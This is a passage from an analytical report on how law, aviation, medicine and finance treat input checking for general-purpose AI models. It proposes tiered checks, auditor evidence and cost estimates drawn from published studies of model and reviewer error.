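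Proskauer writes that the rule would extend to AI-assisted discovery tools. This seems too broad. When a model picks an email out of a million documents, the lawyer offers the email as evidence, not the model's opinion of it. The rule would matter if the lawyer offered the model's summary of all the documents to prove what the company knew.

The rule is a long way from taking effect. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first draft, with the Department of Justice opposed, and took comments until February 2026. Many commenters thought the phrase "machine-generated" was too broad, and some saw no need for a rule yet. Others, including the civil liberties group ACLU, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. At its meeting in May 2026, the committee decided to consult technology experts before going further, and it recommended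 no action on the rule in its report to its parent committee's June meeting.

That consultation took place in Boston on 15 October. It was meant to consider whether the country needs Rule 707 and a separate draft rule on deepfakes, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a discussion of deepfakes and reports no decision on Rule 707. A policy lawyer from OpenAI told the committee that she does not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist. The committee also had a survey in which only 15 of 931 federal judges said a party had challenged a recording or picture as a deepfake, which helps explain why it is not in a hurry.

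Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. Even if the committee revives Rule 707, it would have to publish the revised version for comment again, so on the usual timetable the rule could not take effect before December 2029.

An expert witness who relies on a general-purpose model must still satisfy Rule 702. A lawyer who signs a discovery response still certifies that she made a reasonable inquiry, whether people or software read the documents. She can't meet that duty by saying the model did the search, but the rules do not list the checks she should make.

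### Aviation

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It sets out general specifications and guidance for showing that an AI system is trustworthy, and EASA designed it to match the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA plans a second proposal to apply this framework to particular parts of aviation.

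EASA's approach starts with an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a developer has shown that a system works. In the 2024 edition of its concept paper, which came before the formal proposal, EASA asks developers to build systems that monitor whether their inputs are within those conditions and alert the user when they are not. For example, software that looks for cracks in photographs of turbine blades might have limits on brightness, resolution and blade type. If a photograph is too dark, the software should report that instead of giving a result.

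Input limits are harder to set for a language model. A mechanic may ask about "a rumble after takeoff, worse in the cold", and no list of permitted values can show whether the developer tested that question. The developer can still limit the material around the question, for example by requiring a supported aircraft model and a current manual revision, but these limits would not catch a misleading description of the noise.

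In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third edition of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error, and *symbolic AI*, which uses explicit rules. It also covers more highly automated systems, which may operate with no person present. EASA's announcement does not mention language models. A concept paper is guidance even in final form, and the earlier editions did not bind the companies that used them.

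Maintenance law in both the EU and the United States already requires current manuals and proper release documents. Those duties fall on the approved organisation and its staff. If an assistant retrieves outdated task instructions and a mechanic follows them, the organisation has broken the law, even though no rule covers how to test the assistant.

### Medical software and general chatbots

The FDA regulates a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. A company usually needs FDA permission to sell software that finds tumours on CT scans. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks makers of AI devices to describe the inputs, including whether people or machines enter them and which scanners and scanning methods are compatible. It also asks makers to explain these requirements to users. FDA guidance is not legally binding,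 whether draft or final, but a company that ignores it may find it harder to get permission to sell.

US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not process or analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes or a treatment guideline.
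- It gives recommendations to health professionals, not patients.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

Under the first condition, the form of the input can decide whether the rules apply. Suppose a company sells a tool, built on a general-purpose model, that helps doctors choose a treatment. The tool may be exempt if it reads the radiologist's written report, but it is a device if it reads the CT images. Only the version that reads images would normally need FDA review, although both could receive the wrong patient's file.

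The fourth condition bears on input checking because a doctor can't review the basis for a recommendation without knowing what the software received. The FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support recommended telling the doctor about missing, corrupted or unexpected input data. In January 2026 the FDA revised this guidance and relaxed its approach to some software that gives only one recommendation. The revision could not remove the four conditions because they are in the statute.

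The FDA regulates products and the companies that make them, but generally not how doctors practise medicine, so a doctor who pastes a patient's notes into a general chatbot is largely outside its rules. Whether the chatbot is a medical device depends on the use its maker intends, which the FDA can infer from advertising as well as official instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic advise against using their models on CT scans, which makes it harder to argue that they intend that use. If a company promoted its chatbot to hospitals for reading scans, a disclaimer would probably not keep the chatbot outside the device rules.

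The duty then falls on the doctor and the hospital. After a patient is harmed because the doctor uploaded the wrong file, a court can ask whether the doctor took reasonable care. The answer may depend on what other doctors were doing at the time. US privacy law requires hospitals to protect electronic patient records from improper alteration, but that does not help when the record is unaltered but belongs to another patient.

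### Binding, advisory and missing duties

| Field | Binding in December 2026 | Advisory, or not yet in force | No specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Device law for software sold to read scans; GDPR accuracy duty in the EU | FDA guidance; AI Act from August 2028 for devices | What a doctor must check before using a general chatbot |
| Aviation maintenance | Current manuals and proper release documents | EASA's AI proposals | How to test what a language-model assistant retrieves |
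| Finance | GDPR accuracy duty in the EU; reasons for refusing credit in the US | BCBS 239 principles; SR 26-2, which excludes generative AI; AI Act from December 2027 for consumer credit | How a US bank must check a language model's inputs |
| Legal discovery | The lawyer's certificate of reasonable inquiry | Draft Rule 707, for AI output used at trial | Whether the review model received every document |

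The binding duties mostly concern the decision or the person who makes it, and they apply whether that person used a general-purpose model or paper records. An organisation therefore can't defend a bad input by arguing that no AI rule covered it. But these duties rarely include a method for checking inputs, and regulators or courts usually apply them after something has gone wrong.

Contracts can be more precise than any of these rules, as in the Cerebras lawsuit. A hospital or bank can ask its supplier to put file size limits in writing, show an error message whenever the software shortens a document, and give notice before the limits change. The customer can enforce those terms now, while the AI Act's duties on credit tools do not take effect for another year.

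## Choosing input requirements to match the consequences

Few rules specify input checks for general-purpose models, so most organisations have to decide for themselves how much checking each decision needs. Aviation has a useful principle for the similar question of how thoroughly to test a software tool before relying on it. EASA (2026) applied it to AI in a non-binding September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. Under EASA's approach, if someone fully and independently verifies everything a tool produces, the tool may not need *qualification*, which is formal evidence that it is fit for its use. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

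Aviation already matches requirements for software tools to the consequences of an error. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies the result. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes five levels of qualification, based on how engineers use the tool and what effect it could have. A tool that generates code for the most critical systems needs the highest level. A tool that only tests code needs one of the two lowest, because it can miss an error but can't add one. Similar standards for AI are in preparation. In June, ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, listed a draft ISO standard with an appendix on qualifying AI tools, and an aviation standard planned for the end of the year.

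Checking independently matters most when the input is wrong. A report on the wrong patient's scan will still match that scan, so an independent checker has to start from the patient's record and use it to find the scan.

### Three levels of reliance

The scheme below sorts uses of a model by how much people rely on its output. It combines practices from the four fields, but it is not an existing standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

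- A *drafting aid* writes for someone who already knows the material and will verify every fact, such as a lawyer who has read a contract and wants a first draft of a summary.
- *Checked advice* goes to a person who compares it with the original source before deciding, such as a mechanic who opens the controlled manual after reading an assistant's suggestion.
- *Direct action* covers everything else. Software or a person acts on the output without comparing it with the source, as when a system pays invoices automatically.

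The level depends on what people actually do, regardless of the policy. A loan officer who approves 60 summaries an hour is not comparing them with the applicants' documents, so that system belongs under direct action. EASA similarly warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

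One tool can also fall under two levels. In legal discovery, lawyers may read every document the software selects but only a sample of those it rejects. The selections count as checked advice, but most of the rejections count as direct action because nobody looks at those documents again.

In the table, the *integrator* is the company or team that builds the model into a working product.

| Check | Who runs it | Drafting aid | Checked advice | Direct action |
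|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right subject | Deployer | User looks at the file | Compare two identifiers with the order or case record | The same, using a record that did not come with the file |
| Claimed source | Deployer | Optional | Confirm a random sample with the issuer | Confirm every document that someone could gain by forging |
| Unaltered | Integrator | Optional | Compare hashes of files from outside | Compare hashes of all files |
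| Complete | Integrator, using the deployer's list | User knows what they left out | Compare files and pages with the list | The same, with no required item missing |
| Expected form | Integrator | Provider's error messages | Test formats and permitted values | The same, plus the fields this decision needs |
| Current | Integrator, using the deployer's age limit | User looks at the date | Warn if too old | Stop if too old |
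| Reached the model | Integrator, using the provider's token count | Warn if software shortens a file | Compare the file's size with the limits and the token count | The same, plus removal tests before launch and after each change |
| Hidden instructions | Integrator | Give the model no power to act | The same, and show the reviewer the original | Limit what the system may do, and compare key values with a second source |

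The table assumes that an error could do real harm. Software that sorts a company's post acts directly, but a mistake wastes only a few minutes, so the checks for a drafting aid are enough. If a mistake could kill someone, it makes sense to add checks from the column to the right. A hospital that moves scans only between its own machines could leave out the hashes, since Clunie's view that they are rarely necessary is reasonable when the concern is accidental damage.

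### Who is responsible for what

The deployer has to specify what each decision requires, because nobody else knows that a liver scan must be done without contrast or that a loan file needs three months of bank statements. It also has to supply the list of expected files, set the age limits and give someone time to investigate stops.

The integrator turns those requirements into software that attaches the files, blocks the call to the model when a check fails and keeps the log. The provider is responsible for publishing its limits on size and format, returning an error instead of shortening a file, reporting how much the model received and announcing changes in advance.

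A bank that builds its own tool takes on the integrator's duties as well. When a doctor pastes notes into a public chat app, there is no integrator, so nobody has built a check that can block the request. An app used this way is suitable only as a drafting aid.

### What stops the process, and what an auditor should see

| Level | What stops the process | Evidence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting aid | A missing or unreadable file | A list of permitted uses, and some drafts beside the finished versions |
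| Checked advice | A wrong identifier, a missing required file, or a file too long for the model | Logs of stops and overrides with reasons, and a sample of reviewers' decisions before and after they saw the output |
| Direct action | Any failed check, or any check that did not run | The exact input for each decision, results of tests with planted errors, and a comparison of cases due with cases processed |

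Stopping before the model runs follows ordinary clinical practice. According to Khan and colleagues, clinicians first confirm the body part, view, type of scan, side and orientation, and do not go on to a diagnosis if any is wrong.

An auditor should ask for evidence both that a check exists and that it works. The simplest test is to plant errors and count how many the check catches. If it catches 59 in a row, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of errors of that kind. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Swapping a man's scan for a woman's is too easy a test if most real mix-ups involve patients with similar names.

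Human review should also be backed by evidence that it works. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting the changes from right to wrong as well as the corrections. The record should include the treatment or follow-up chosen as well as the diagnosis. In the breast-imaging experiment in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, when trainee radiologists classified an image correctly but the AI's estimate was wrong, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases.

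### What the checks cost in an invented hospital

Suppose a hospital sends a model 100,000 scans a year, of which 50 are for the wrong patient and 500 are incomplete. An identity check catches 90% of the wrong-patient scans, which leaves 5. A completeness check catches 95% of the incomplete ones, which leaves 25. Together, the two checks also stop 1% of the good scans, or about 1,000 a year. If staff need five minutes to clear each one, that takes about 83 hours a year.

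At £30 an hour, the false stops cost £2,500. The checks catch 520 errors, so each error costs about £5 to catch, excluding the cost of building the checks. That is well worth paying even if an error usually just wastes ten minutes of a radiologist's time.

A stricter identity check is harder to justify. Suppose it catches 98% of wrong-patient scans but stops 5% of good scans instead of 1%. It misses one wrong-patient scan instead of five, but adds about 4,000 false stops. Those take 333 hours and cost £10,000, or £2,500 for each extra error caught.

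Whether the stricter setting is worth its cost depends on how the scan is used. If a radiologist reads every scan and usually notices a mix-up, the average missed error may cost less than £2,500. If the result goes straight into a radiotherapy plan, a missed error could cost far more. The hospital could use the stricter setting only for scans that lead to surgery or radiotherapy. If those are 5% of all scans, the setting adds about 200 false stops a year and costs £500.

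These sums leave out delay. Staff may need only five minutes to clear a stop, but the scan could wait overnight before anyone looks at it. For a patient with a suspected stroke, that wait matters much more than the staff cost. The stop should therefore block only the model, so that a radiologist can still read the scan.

### When staff wave alarms through

The calculation also assumes that staff investigate every stop. If they dismiss some without looking, many of the errors that the checks caught will still reach the model.

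| Stops waved through | Wrong-patient scans that reach the model | Incomplete scans that reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 |
| 20% | 14 | 120 |
| 50% | 28 | 263 |
| 87% | 44 | 438 |

The last row is plausible. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a median override rate of 87% for drug interaction warnings (range 49% to 96%). *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that false alarms can lead clinicians to override warnings out of habit and miss the true ones. But an override may also be justified, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out. An auditor therefore needs the reasons for overrides and the response times as well as the override rate.

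A stricter check can let more wrong inputs reach the model. With the stricter identity setting, the check misses one wrong-patient scan and stops 49. If the extra false alarms lead staff to approve more than about 8% of stopped scans without investigating, more than five wrong-patient scans will reach the model, which is more than with the looser setting when staff investigate every stop.

The best remedy is fewer false alarms. One hospital in the drug-alert review gave its staff an average of 48 alerts per admission, and later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. It withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts, and more staff accepted the new version. Other options include ranking alerts by severity and requiring a reason before anyone overrides a serious one. Each has proved workable at individual sites, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems,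 nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*.

Some safeguards prevent errors without an alarm. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* studied more than 2.5 million orders and found fewer orders for the wrong patient when the record displayed the patient's photograph. The photographs took no extra staff time and interrupted nobody. For an identity mismatch under direct action, the software should have no "continue anyway" button and should require staff to correct the input or ask a second person to release it.

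### Fixed rules around a language model

Two systems published in 2026 use *deterministic* checks, which always give the same result for the same input. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes one of them, HAIMEDA, which helps an expert witness in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices. Before the model writes a section, ordinary software checks the material against a set of rules. It blocks the call to the model if something essential is missing and gives a warning for smaller gaps.

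For one kind of section, the rules require either the device's type, serial number and category, or its category, a description of the damage and the party involved. If the text contains a safety-critical term, they also require a type of failure and a risk category. In 100 test runs, the software detected every missing required item, and checks averaged less than 20 milliseconds. The rules list exactly what to look for, which makes perfect detection easier to achieve. They can't verify that a serial number belongs to the right device.

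*Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (Nam, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes the second system, which checks medical research papers written with help from a language model. It runs checks at a gate after each stage of the work and stops if one fails. It also keeps a manifest with a SHA-256 hash of each input file and results table. It uses a fixed rule wherever one can settle the question, and leaves only matters of interpretation to a person or model.

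The researchers planted 27 errors. The fixed rules found all of them, and a language model asked to review the paper found 11. The comparison favours the rules because the researchers had written them for those kinds of error, and because some of the errors were in program code or reference files that the model did not see. The rules raised no false alarms on the matching error-free files, but one misfired in a demonstration because it was written for a table organised differently.

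### Objections to strict requirements

An input rule can require the latest version of a contract without requiring a particular file type, and HAIMEDA's alternative sets of evidence show that a gate can accept more than one form. Strict formats could remove the flexibility that makes general-purpose models useful. A lawyer may choose such a model because it accepts a photographed contract, a chain of emails and a spreadsheet in the same request. Even a flexible gate will sometimes reject an unusual file that would have been adequate, because people can write rules only for situations they foresee. The user can still ask for a draft and verify it by hand.

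Human review of the output, which many organisations would cite as a safeguard, often helps, but reviewers sometimes abandon a correct answer when the model is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone and then with a model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

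The numbers are small, and the doctors judged for themselves whether the sources supported the answer. Still, the result is especially worrying for wrong inputs. If a model accurately summarises another patient's letter, the letter supports the summary, so a reviewer who follows the citation has good reason to accept it.

Other experiments give very different estimates of how often people follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images, which would be a high error rate for a product in real use.

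In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by contrast, wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in only 38 of 560 pathology assessments (about 7%). That total includes cases in which the AI was right, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Time pressure did not change the rate, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In both experiments, reviewers missed enough errors that an organisation should not rely on them to catch a wrong file that software could have stopped. Review also takes time. In a test with one expert and six reports, HAIMEDA cut the total time for a report by 30%, but the time spent on final review doubled.

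Another objection is that better models will detect wrong inputs themselves, and they have probably improved at this. In *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), the best model, Claude 3.5, detected only 35.0% of mismatches between a patient's notes and an image, and GPT-4o detected 8.8%. Those models are now old, and the later study of "mirage" answers found that two of three newer models nearly always declined to answer when an image was missing.

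*Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a wrong file can distort how a model reads the right ones. The researchers showed 40 artificial photographs of mostly harmless features, such as acne, to Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The models reported a serious abnormality that was not there in 25% to 37.5% of the photographs. When the researchers added a real chest X-ray that suggested an unrelated disease, the rate rose to between 45% and 57.5%. The models tended to reinterpret the photograph to fit the X-ray, for example by describing acne as chickenpox. Each photograph could have come from the same patient as the X-ray, so the study did not test whether the models would notice a wrong patient.

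Missing material is harder for models to detect than wrong material. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to compare clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. They tested eight ways of asking, with the model's reasoning turned off. When someone had added or altered a fact, the model rated the faulty note below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, it did so only 50% to 63% of the time (50% is chance).

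The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods found only 36.9% of the faulty notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. This supports using a manifest, so that the model doesn't have to infer what is missing.

Some input errors will also remain undetectable from the input alone, however much models improve. If a model receives only a clear scan of a 60-year-old man, nothing in it shows that the doctor ordered the scan for a different 60-year-old man. A model with access to the order could find the error by comparing the two patient numbers, but ordinary software does that more cheaply and reliably.

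Running these checks costs little, even for a small organisation. A clinic with 2,000 scans a year and the same error rates as the invented hospital would have about 20 false stops a year, which together would take less than two hours to clear. HAIMEDA runs on one powerful desktop computer, and Nam and colleagues released their software free of charge.

The harder part is writing and testing the rules, which takes about as long for 2,000 scans as for 100,000. The clinic would also see only one wrong-patient scan a year, too few to measure how well its identity check works. It is better off buying a product with the checks built in and asking the integrator for the results of tests with planted errors. If it can't get those results, it can still use a model to draft letters that a doctor checks line by line.
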